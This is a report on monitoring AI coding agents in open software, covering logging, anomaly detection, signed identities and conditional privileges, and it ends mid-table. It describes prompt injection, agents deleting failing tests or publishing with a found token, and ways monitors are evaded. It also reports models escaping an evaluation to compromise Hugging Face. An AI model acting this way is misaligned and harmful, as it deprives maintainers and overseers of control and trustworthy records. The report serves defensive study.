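# Monitoring AI agents and limiting their privileges in open software ecosystems

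## AI agents in open software and the three controls on them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling software tools. Since the first half of 2025, agents have become regular contributors to open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and offer changes to. They write code, propose changes, start automated builds and, if given access, publish software for others to install. This report covers three controls on this activity. Monitoring records and examines what an agent does. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from past patterns. Conditional privilege makes an agent's permissions depend on the circumstances and how risky the action is.

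AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million of the changes proposed on GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code, in September 2026, according to its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the report's totals generally include private projects as well as open ones, and that they measure activity, not code quality. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the agent share is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it can detect.

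### Where open software gets made

A code host, such as GitHub, is a website that stores the source code of many projects and the history of every change. Each project has a repository there, and developers save their work to it as commits, which are small labelled sets of changes. A stranger who wants to fix a bug usually cannot write to the project's repository, so she makes her own copy (a fork), changes it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her changes into the original. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that she needs no permission from the original project to push changes to her fork, and that the arrangement is popular with open-source projects because newcomers can start work without coordinating with anyone.

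The pull request is also where review happens. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page shows a description with comments, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the changed files line by line. If the reviewer is satisfied, someone authorized to merge the change does so.

Build jobs run the automated checks. On GitHub, an event such as opening a pull request triggers a workflow, which runs one or more jobs on a temporary machine. A job is a list of commands that compile the code, run the tests and sometimes publish the result. The list is stored in a file in the repository, so a pull request can propose changes to the instructions that will test it. Some jobs also have access to passwords and keys. For both reasons, GitHub asks reviewers to carefully check any change to workflow files before they let the jobs run.

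Developers upload finished software to a package registry. npm, the registry for the JavaScript language, is a database of packages, each containing software and a description of it. Other developers can install a package with one command and build on it, which makes it a dependency of their project. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a bad release can reach projects whose developers have never heard of the package at fault.

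An open software ecosystem consists of code hosts, registries and the projects on them. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes into a project or release it. In some projects only maintainers can write to the repository, while in others they are just the people named in the README file. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* leaves the definition to each project. Many small projects have only one or two maintainers.

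### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it to act. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a request in a fixed format, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then reads the result and outputs its next request. A tool call is one such action, with its inputs and result, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a pull request. The trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one session. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and holds its credentials.

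In this arrangement, every action passes through code outside the model, which can log or refuse it. But that code may not be able to determine what an action means. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fuzzy security boundary. A rule about individual keystrokes fails when the agent does the same thing another way, while a rule about broad intentions gives the code nothing definite to check. A coding agent that can run any command is hard to control this way because the call "run this script" reveals very little about what the script will do.

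A code host or registry checks a credential before it accepts a tool call that would change anything there. The credential is usually a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. Tokens can be restricted. The npm tokens that GitHub (2022) introduced let their owner choose which packages a token covers, whether it can write or only read, which network addresses it works from and when it expires. They also work without a second authentication step so that unattended programs can use them. Any person, script or agent that holds such a token can use it.

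In practice, many agents have much more access than a narrow token would give them. Gumbley and Ryan observe in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their work, and that an assistant running on a developer's machine can use those privileges too, sometimes to reach production systems. GitHub's hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, is among the more tightly restricted. It can push to only one branch (a separate line of work within the repository) and cannot approve or merge a pull request. Those limits apply only to that product, while an agent that someone runs on a laptop with a personal token has whatever limits the token has.

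### An agent that updates dependencies

The running example is a small JavaScript library with a few dozen dependencies, whose authors keep releasing new versions. An agent checks for new versions, updates the library to use them, runs the library's tests and opens a pull request for a maintainer to review. With the right token, the agent could also publish a new release of the library.

Maintainers have long used bots to update a library's dependencies. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 403,000 pull requests from Dependabot and 120,000 from Renovate, a similar bot, over an undated 30-day period. These bots follow fixed rules. A language model can also, for example, read the release notes for a dependency's new version and rewrite the library's code to fit, but this extra ability makes its behaviour harder to foresee.

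| Step | Permission the agent needs | What a failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dependency list and the notes on new versions | Read access to the repository and the web | Text by strangers enters the agent's working material |
| Change version numbers and adapt the code | Write access to a working copy | The operator throws the copy away |
| Install the new versions and run the tests | Running commands on a machine | Code by strangers runs beside any secrets on that machine |
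| Open a pull request | Write access to one branch or fork | A maintainer loses time and closes it |
| Publish a release | A publishing token for the package | Users install the bad version before anyone withdraws it |

Risk does not rise steadily down the table, since running the tests looks routine but is riskier than opening the pull request. Publishing differs from the other actions because its effects immediately reach beyond the project. Since May 2026, npm has let an automated job upload a release to a queue, where it waits until a human maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). A project can restrict its automated publishing to this route, but it has to opt in and change its build jobs to match.

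### Four reasons for harm

The dependency agent could do harm for four quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may simply make a mistake. Suppose a new version of a dependency rounds numbers differently, no test covers the rounding, and the agent reports in good faith that everything works. Human contributors make this sort of mistake every day, but an agent acts faster and more widely. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) cites evidence that once a model has tools, its errors turn into irreversible actions, such as faulty calls to outside services.

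Someone may also mislead the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. For example, the notes on a new version might tell any agent reading them to add another package. Christodorescu and colleagues show why it is hard to forbid agents to take instructions from what they read. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool, and the documentation consists of instructions. In their account, a useful instruction differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where text came from. A web browser tracks which address each script came from, whereas everything an agent reads ends up in the same stream of text.

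A third possibility is that the agent exceeds its scope to finish the task, without any attacker involved. If the new version breaks a test, the agent may delete the test. If something else won't work until the fix is in a published release, the agent may publish one using a token it finds on the machine. Each step is competent and serves the goal the agent was given, and it resembles behaviour that people want. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that must summarise one issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests), finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. Most users would be pleased. The only clear difference between this and deleting the test is whether the operator would have agreed if asked.

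Finally, the operator may mean harm, in which case the agent can be doing exactly what the operator intends. The operator's supervision then offers no protection, so the code host, the registry and the maintainers must defend against the agent.

Error, a hostile operator, prompt injection and overreach can all produce the same pull request, such as one that adds an unfamiliar package. Better tests would help against error but do little against a hostile operator. Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent's instructions helps against injection but not against overreach. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of such agents and found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. About 66% dealt with what goes into the agent, mainly prompt injection. Only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, where an agent misuses a tool or breaks out of its confinement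 and where monitoring and privilege limits apply.

### Who sees what, and who is in charge

Three parties each see different evidence about an agent. The operator can see everything the agent did, including failed tests, repeated attempts and deletions, if it keeps a full trace. The platform (the code host or registry) sees account activity, such as which token someone used, from where, how often, and across how many projects. The maintainer sees only the contribution, including its description, the changed lines and the test results.

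When an agent finds a publishing token and uses it, the operator's trace shows the agent opening the file that held the token. The registry receives a package published with a valid token, perhaps from an unusual address. The maintainer sees nothing until the release is out.

Neither the platform nor the maintainer can be sure whether an agent is at work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, studied the adoption of coding agents through the traces they leave in configuration files and in commit and pull request metadata. An agent that leaves no such traces cannot be distinguished from its operator. Some products have better safeguards. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that every commit by that agent also names the developer who assigned the task, and that the person who requested a pull request cannot approve it. Maintainers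 also have more to read when agents contribute. Rojas reports that 87% of the pull requests started by agents changed several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent.

Inside a company, one employer can own the agents, the code and the logs, and can order any agent shut off. Nobody has that control in an open ecosystem. The operator can stop the agent, but may be a stranger to the project with no duty to keep a record of what the agent did or share it. The party with the best evidence is therefore often not the one harmed, and if the operator is hostile, that party is the one causing the harm. The code host can suspend an account but cannot stop a program running on somebody else's computer. A maintainer can reject a contribution, but the agent can still submit a similar one to another project. A registry can withdraw a release, but cannot remove it from machines that have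 already installed it. Refusing contributions from strangers would solve much of this, but it would also end the open collaboration that produced the software.

### How the three controls fit together

Monitoring collects evidence of what an agent does. A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs and can stop it, while an offline monitor reviews traces afterwards. Detection compares new activity with the agent's usual behaviour, or baseline, and raises alerts about anomalies. For example, if a dependency agent has opened small pull requests every Monday for a year and then asks for the publishing token on a Thursday night, that is an anomaly, whether or not it breaks a rule. Restricting an agent's privileges limits the damage when monitoring and detection both fail, because an agent with no route to the token cannot publish.

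The controls also support one another. An alert can be grounds for withdrawing a permission, a refused request gives the monitor evidence, and a long clean record may justify broader permissions. Removing one control weakens the others. Detection needs a record to analyze, and an alert that arrives ten minutes after a release is mostly useful for the clean-up.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that even a very good monitor is not enough if it relies on a language model, because it gives only a statistical guarantee. They imagine one that correctly refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Christodorescu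 and colleagues therefore advise adding limits that ordinary code enforces and that hold whatever the model outputs.

The best known of these limits is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Its classic statement is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper on guarding stored information against unauthorised use. Saltzer had published five design principles in 1974, and the joint paper expanded them to eight, according to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a 2012 retrospective. The 1975 argument for least privilege was primarily about accidents and errors, and only partly about deliberate misuse. The principle suits agents well because a narrow permission works the same way whether an agent makes a mistake, follows an injected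 instruction or does more than it was asked.

It is now harder to know what permissions a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program and acts on a request in ordinary language. If a user tells it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, it should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change, and by now the agent has read text by strangers that might influence any new choice of permissions. Wiping the agent's memory would be safe, but it would lose everything it had learned so far.

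One response is conditional privilege, which is permission that someone grants, prices, delays or withdraws according to the risk of the action and the circumstances. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes an early form of the idea, the "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, "thereby introducing an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Staged publishing on npm is very nearly a prescript. The dependency agent can do an ordinary week's work with read access and one branch, and nobody needs to review those permissions again. The publishing token is the hard case because the agent rarely needs it and a mistake made with it spreads furthest.

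## What a monitor records and whom it can attribute it to

Suppose the dependency agent updates one package, a parser. The table shows a log of the session. Four more fields each keep the same value in every row: the agent's identity (dep-agent-07), its model version, the operator (the library's maintainers) and the task ("update outdated dependencies").

| No. | Time | Tool | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
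| 1 | 09:00:02 | Read file | Dependency list | 34 packages |
| 2 | 09:00:09 | Fetch web page | Release notes, parser 4.2 | Two pages of text |
| 3 | 09:00:31 | Edit file | Parser 4.1 becomes 4.2 | Saved |
| 4 | 09:00:40 | Run command | Install packages | Finished, no errors |
| 5 | 09:01:22 | Run command | Run tests | 212 passed |
| 6 | 09:02:05 | Open pull request | Branch "parser-4.2" | Opened |

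Researchers suggest recording a few more fields. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and listed the permission behind each action as worth logging. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording a sequence number, the reason a policy allowed or refused the action, and a link to the operating system's records. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also includes the token used, so that an investigator can find every call in a session that relied on it.

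Nothing in the table would look wrong if the new parser at event 4 had included an install script that read the file where a maintainer keeps the npm publishing token. Whether anyone could discover the read depends on what else they recorded.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The table consists of tool calls, which the operator can log with little overhead in the code that runs them. Many products do this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that represents a trace as spans. A span records one step and, according to Google Cloud's *Access traces and spans*, has a start and end time, an ID and a link to related spans.

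Tool calls record what the agent asked for more reliably than what happened. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a span may record a declaration rather than an effect on the machine, in which case it doesn't independently prove that the effect occurred. In event 4, for example, the log shows that the install command finished but not what it ran. Some logged actions are also impossible to interpret. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor on recorded runs of office agents. Two of the harmful runs it missed depended on browser clicks that the benchmark had logged by element number, without the text on the button.

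The model's written reasoning can help explain why an agent acted. If the agent had added an unfamiliar package, its reasoning might show whether it was following the release notes or fixing a broken test, which the pull request alone would not reveal. The operator can keep this text if the model's vendor exposes it, but the code host and the maintainer normally don't get it. The text is the agent's own account, and a later section discusses how far to trust it. Zhang and colleagues note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning. In the parser example, even honest reasoning would not help, because the script read the token and no information about that reached the model.

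A monitor that records operating-system events would detect the script. A program normally has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program or open a file, and a monitor in the kernel can record these requests whether or not the agent's software reports them. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for Linux. The monitor marks the agent's process, and the mark spreads to any process the agent starts, any file a marked process writes, and any process that reads a marked file. When a marked child process ends, its parent is marked too.

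In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, a second process renamed it, and an unrelated program on the machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that traces tool calls and model calls, could not track the file after it left the agent's application. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two kinds of machine, and slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers had scripted the chain in advance, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would help with an agent in real use. Agent-Warden does not track network connections or files that a program maps into memory, and it creates some false links because it marks the parent of every finished child process. It also cannot determine what the agent was trying to do. Only someone who administers the machine can install such a monitor, which means the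 operator, or the code host if the agent runs there.

Network traffic would show whether the token left the machine. A firewall can log the address, time and volume of each connection, but encryption usually hides the content. A connection from an install script to an unknown server strongly suggests that the token was sent out, but the operator can infer very little from a connection to GitHub, which the agent contacts anyway.

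*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gets past the encryption by reading the model's traffic in plain text on the agent's own machine. It then links each model response to kernel events by checking which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both. In one test, text planted on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model read the result and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. AgentSight slowed three developer tasks by 2.9% on average, with a high of 4.9% for writing code.

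The code host and the registry can always monitor credential use. They can log which token was used, when, from which IP address and for what, but not whether a person, a script or an agent used it.

### From a credential to an agent, and from an agent to a person

If the maintainers give three agents the same token, the code host records all their actions under one user. If one agent then misbehaves, the maintainers cannot tell from those records which one it is, and they cannot withdraw its access without stopping the other two.

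In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Only 36% give an agent a dedicated identity, according to Help Net Security's article on the survey, *Who owns AI agent access?*. These figures overlap because many organisations do more than one of these things. 68% cannot clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did, and small volunteer projects probably do no better.

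*AI Identity* (2026) rules out recognising an agent by its habits, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. Someone therefore has to issue each agent an identity. The usual proposal is to give each agent its own pair of cryptographic keys. The agent, or the software that runs it, signs each action with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Maintainers can then tell the agents apart and block one without blocking the others. *AI Identity* also cites guidance that every issued identity should have a registry entry and an owner of record.

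*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states the aim as knowing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". It calls for credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and cannot be transferred between agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system in China, links the action to the agent through a signature or a verified credential, and the agent's key to a person through a certificate. It acknowledges that side effects outside these channels require ordinary investigation. The parser's install script would require this because it signed nothing.

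Signed identities let a monitor distinguish between agents that would look the same if they shared a token, but a signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures, and a hostile operator can choose not to register.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where the operator does not cooperate. Its main example is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in its evaluation. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way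 to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

The victim had records of the agent's actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, while the model's vendor had detailed logs tied to a customer account but no efficient way to find the right session. Chocron and colleagues propose linking these records with a canary, a distinctive string such as a made-up reference code. An authorised body places the canary where the agent will read it, then asks the vendor to search its logs for that string within a narrow time window. For example, if an unknown agent were flooding a project with pull requests, the code host's abuse team could put a canary in a review comment.

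They report near-perfect detection when nobody tries to evade the method. An operator can try to evade it by paraphrasing incoming text before it reaches the model, so they also designed canaries that are part of the text's meaning, which the agent needs for its task. The method does not work on an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware. This is a serious gap in open software, where anyone can download a capable model.

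### One format for many agents

Agents from different makers can be compared only if their logs share a common format. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and has modest standing. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, is the sole author, and the IETF lists the April version as an individual draft outside any publication stream. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most. The April version expired on 17 October, but Sharif had issued a revision in August that is valid until 27 February 2027.

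An event in this format is a small block of structured text. It must contain the format version, a unique ID, identifiers for the agent and the environment it runs in, the time, a sequence number, a fingerprint of the previous event, a type, a category such as "tool" or "delegation", and the details. The example event, a payment, gives the tool's name and inputs, the duration and the outcome "allowed". The required fields do not include the operator, the task or the model version, although a change of model is a separate event. An investigator who had only the required fields would have to look up the operator elsewhere.

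The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that is calculated from the event and changes if anyone alters it. Since event 5 contains the hash of event 4, and event 6 the hash of event 5, deleting or editing event 4 breaks the chain. The agent or its environment signs each event, and a separate program, the collector, checks the signature before passing the event on. The collector rejects unsigned events, and a gap in the sequence numbers triggers an alert. However, if the last few events are missing, this goes undetected until a later one arrives, and someone who holds the signing key can rebuild the whole chain undetected unless a copy exists somewhere else.

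The draft also lets an agent's baselines move with it between hosts. A baseline is a statistical summary of the agent's behaviour: events per minute, mix of categories, number of different tools, cost per task and hours of activity. One baseline covers the last 24 hours and another covers 90 days. When an agent moves, its old host can send the new one a signed copy with an expiry date. Agents can also belong to a peer group, such as all dependency agents, if a recognised authority signs the membership list. This is the difficult part for open software, because the draft leaves the choice of authority to be settled elsewhere. By the draft's own account, it also cannot detect a malicious agent whose behaviour always stays within its baseline.

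The format has competitors, and no format has become the standard yet. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, defines signed records of agent conversations that include reasoning as well as tool calls.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a working service with a narrower reach. The service works offline, reading an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces from storage, so it adds no delay to the agent's work. Statistical models that need little compute pick out unusual sessions, and further analysis examines those sessions and their individual tool calls. To qualify, an agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime, use Google's Python development kit, keep its logs in the United States, and record the full text of prompts and responses. Customers have to request access and then switch the service on for each agent. An agent that sends no telemetry does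 not appear in the list of agents to monitor, and neither does one on a contributor's laptop, where many of the agents in open-source projects run.

### Keeping the log, and what it costs

An agent that can run any command on a machine can usually also edit the files there, including its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. An agent might also delete its log by accident when told to clean up a full disk.

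The remedy is to send each event, as it happens, to storage that accepts new entries but no changes. Zhang and colleagues use a separate logging environment where agents can add events but cannot read or modify existing ones. An agent can still act in ways that look innocent in the log, but it cannot alter the log afterwards. This does not help outsiders if the operator is hostile, because the operator controls the storage.

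Full recording is expensive. Zheng and colleagues monitored a team of six coding agents that produced 3,153 events even after merging, and Sharif estimates that agents generate events ten to a thousand times as fast as human users. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises storing identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content. A hash can prove that a surviving copy is genuine but can't restore deleted content, so this approach saves money only to the extent that the operator is willing to lose some of the content.

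Privacy is another reason to limit what a monitor records. A complete log of the dependency agent would include private code, the names and messages of people who filed bug reports, and the publishing token if the agent ever opened the file containing it, which would make the log worth stealing. Sharif's draft requires implementers to minimise personal data, encrypt what they store and delete it on schedule. Sharif acknowledges that deletion conflicts with the draft's own hash chain, because erasing an event at someone's request can damage the proof that the rest of the log is intact.

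### When the trail crosses several services

Even perfect logs can miss harm when each covers only part of the work. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study that tests personal agents, includes a billing task with 12 steps across four services. The agent gathered customer, payment and support details for a legitimate purpose, then in the last step posted them in a channel that outsiders could read. The payment, order and ticket services had received only legitimate requests, and the messaging service received an ordinary message.

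The same thing happens when one agent divides a job among others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that sends each piece of a harmful task to a different sub-agent, so a monitor can detect the harm only by reading all the traces together. This is possible when one operator controls every agent, but it still takes work. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, and anyone following a request has to join the logs. If the agents passed along a shared trace identifier, the logs could be joined directly.

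Different products also record different things. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an action in one agent framework may leave no record in another's monitoring, and that changes spread over several agents can look legitimate when someone reviews them one by one. Wang and colleagues caution that records with the same structure can still mean different things, which limits how much a common format would help.

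In open software the fragments also belong to separate organisations. If someone used the stolen token from the parser example, the evidence would be split between the maintainers' machine, npm and the code host. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that in open environments no central party has the standing to require agents to carry an identity, and that shared infrastructure exists only where volunteers build it. A trace identifier carried from the agent's session through the code host to npm would connect the three records, but only if all three parties agreed to pass it on.

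## Learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it

An operator with a complete log still has to find the few events that matter. Rules such as "never open the file with the publishing token" help, but they only cover dangers someone anticipated. Anomaly detection instead flags whatever departs from a baseline of normal behaviour. In the parser example, a detector trained on a year of updates could flag an install script that opens the token file, even if nobody had written a rule about that file. It would also flag a lot of harmless new behaviour, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

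### From user profiles to system calls

Dorothy Denning set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally, so a program could detect break-ins by keeping a profile of each user's habits and comparing new records with it. The research institute SRI later built NIDES, which learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole, and flagged large deviations.

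In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) studied programs rather than people because people's habits vary a lot. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as "open" or "read". For each call, they noted which calls followed it within the next few positions. In their worked example, a new run differs from a normal run of eight calls in one call. With a window of three positions, that change causes 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

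Their main test used sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent it 112 messages designed to cover every normal kind of use. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct patterns, far more regular behaviour than they had expected. With windows of six calls, successful break-ins through sendmail caused mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. An accidental forwarding loop, in which two accounts send the same message back and forth, caused mismatches in 1.8%, more than some of the break-ins did.

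Forrest and colleagues attributed the regularity to the static code of most programs, which has system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such fixed places, because the model selects each tool call afresh. The method also ignored the inputs to each call and would miss an intruder who used another person's account, since the programs would run as usual. Both gaps matter more for agents, and a stolen publishing token creates the second problem.

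The method still suits the ordinary code that runs around an agent, even if the agent itself is erratic. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists useful signals for containers, the isolated environments in which many build jobs run. These signals include a program that has never run on any of the organisation's machines and a set of system calls that is unusual for the job. For services, the paper lists a connection to a new outside address.

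### Scoring a trace by its average surprise

Forrest and colleagues checked only whether a pattern had occurred before. They suggested that a later version could use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. This leads to a simple anomaly score for a trace of n steps:

score = −(1/n) × Σ log p(next call | previous call)

Here p is the probability, estimated from past traces, that this call follows the previous one, and log is the natural logarithm. The surprise of a step is −log p, which is zero for a step that always happens and grows as the step becomes rarer. The score is the average surprise of the steps in the trace.

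Suppose the dependency agent has just read the dependency list. In past runs, the probability that it fetched release notes next was 0.5, that it then edited a file was 0.8, and that it then installed packages was 0.6. The three surprises are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.51, so the score is about 0.48. If the agent instead follows the edit by opening the file that contains the publishing token, which has a probability of 0.001, that step has a surprise of 6.91 and raises the score to about 2.6. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 would raise an alert.

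Suppose instead that the release notes point to a migration guide in an unusual format, and the agent opens it with a converter it rarely uses. If this step also has a probability of 0.001, the score is again about 2.6. The formula does not measure harm. A high score is evidence that something unusual happened, and a person or another program has to judge whether it matters.

Rarity can be a misleading sign of trouble, as data from a real agent show. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) sorted the steps in 347 traces from one production agent into exploring, executing, planning and verifying. After an executing step, the agent executed again 68% of the time and verified its work only 2.1% of the time. By the formula above, the surprise is 0.39 for executing again and 3.86 for verifying, so a detector trained on these traces would score verifying as about ten times as surprising. All 20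 tasks in which the agent verified directly after executing succeeded. This is weak evidence that verifying helps, because the agent succeeded at 92.5% of all tasks, and at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen by luck about a fifth of the time. The only three-step pattern with significantly more failures was planning, exploring and planning again, which was hardly rare, occurring in 42 tasks.

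The average also hides brief events. If the agent opens the token file once among 99 ordinary steps, the score rises only from 0.48 to 0.54. A detector can avoid this by scoring short stretches of a trace or only the most surprising step, but it will then raise more alerts about harmless oddities.

The results also depend heavily on which calls the detector treats as the same. If it records only the tool name, opening the token file and opening the README both count as "read file", and the score barely changes. If it uses the full file path, a coding agent working in a new repository keeps producing unfamiliar steps.

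### Learning a whole workflow

A model of adjacent pairs ignores everything before the previous step, so it cannot detect that step nine contradicts step two. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns a whole workflow and checks its order and logic. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, only the name, inputs, result and order of the tool calls, which an operator can collect at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

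Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches each department's checklist. TraceAegis learns this workflow from normal traces in three steps:

1. It recovers the levels of the tools. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has had in any trace, and the algorithm then reduces these numbers until every trace passes through the levels in order. Some patients go to orthopaedics before psychiatry and others go the other way round, so both departments end up on the same level and their order no longer matters.
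2. It cuts each trace into execution units, which take one call from each level. A trace that runs from keywords to triage to orthopaedics to psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges the rules for units with the same calls. "Knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" become one rule that accepts either symptom.

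TraceAegis cuts each new trace into units in the same way. The structural check tests whether each unit has occurred before, so a trace that reaches a department without going through triage fails. If the trace passes, a language model runs the semantic check, which compares the details of the trace with the conditions in the rule. A trace in which the triage tool sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry fails this check, even though every call came in the usual order. The dependency agent would fail in a similar way if release notes about the parser led it to change an unrelated package.

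Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half a familiar sequence with the wrong content.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the detector flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis scored 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the traces without TraceAegis. With Gemma 3 27B, the weakest model in the test, TraceAegis scored 0.814 and 0.739.

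Wrong content was harder to detect than an unfamiliar sequence of calls. In the purchasing scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 130 of the 150 familiar sequences that had wrong content, but with Gemma it caught only 64. The order of calls is easy to check in a fixed workflow, while judging the content takes a capable model.

The published precision and accuracy imply that the test used equal numbers of benign and abnormal traces, and that about 10 of 300 benign clinic traces triggered alerts. Precision would be much lower in real use, where attacks are rare, as a later section explains.

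Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses in production to search code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers had planted. Of their tests, this one comes closest to monitoring an agent that works with software, but they don't report how many false alarms it produced.

All three agents follow a workflow designed in advance, and the clinic traces average fewer than five calls. A coding agent instead edits a file, runs the tests, reads another file and edits again. The algorithm puts tools in such a loop on the same level, so the execution units shrink to single calls. The structural check can then only show whether the agent has used a tool before. The method suits the dependency agent better as long as the tests pass, because most updates follow the same six steps. When a test fails, the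 agent starts looping like any other coding agent, and this is also when it is most likely to overreach.

### What a detector loses without the content

Privacy rules or a lack of access may leave a detector with only metadata, such as tool names and response sizes. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much this weakens detection. Its main dataset covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed a tool's inputs, its responses, or both.

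Zavrak gave some detectors only the tool name, the response length and a numerical fingerprint of the inputs, and gave others embeddings of the inputs and responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

The study's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the operator's alert threshold, so the operator cannot infer from a good value how many alerts to expect.

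| Detector | What it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Metadata | 0.64 |
| Four kinds of neural network | Content | 0.89 to 0.92 |
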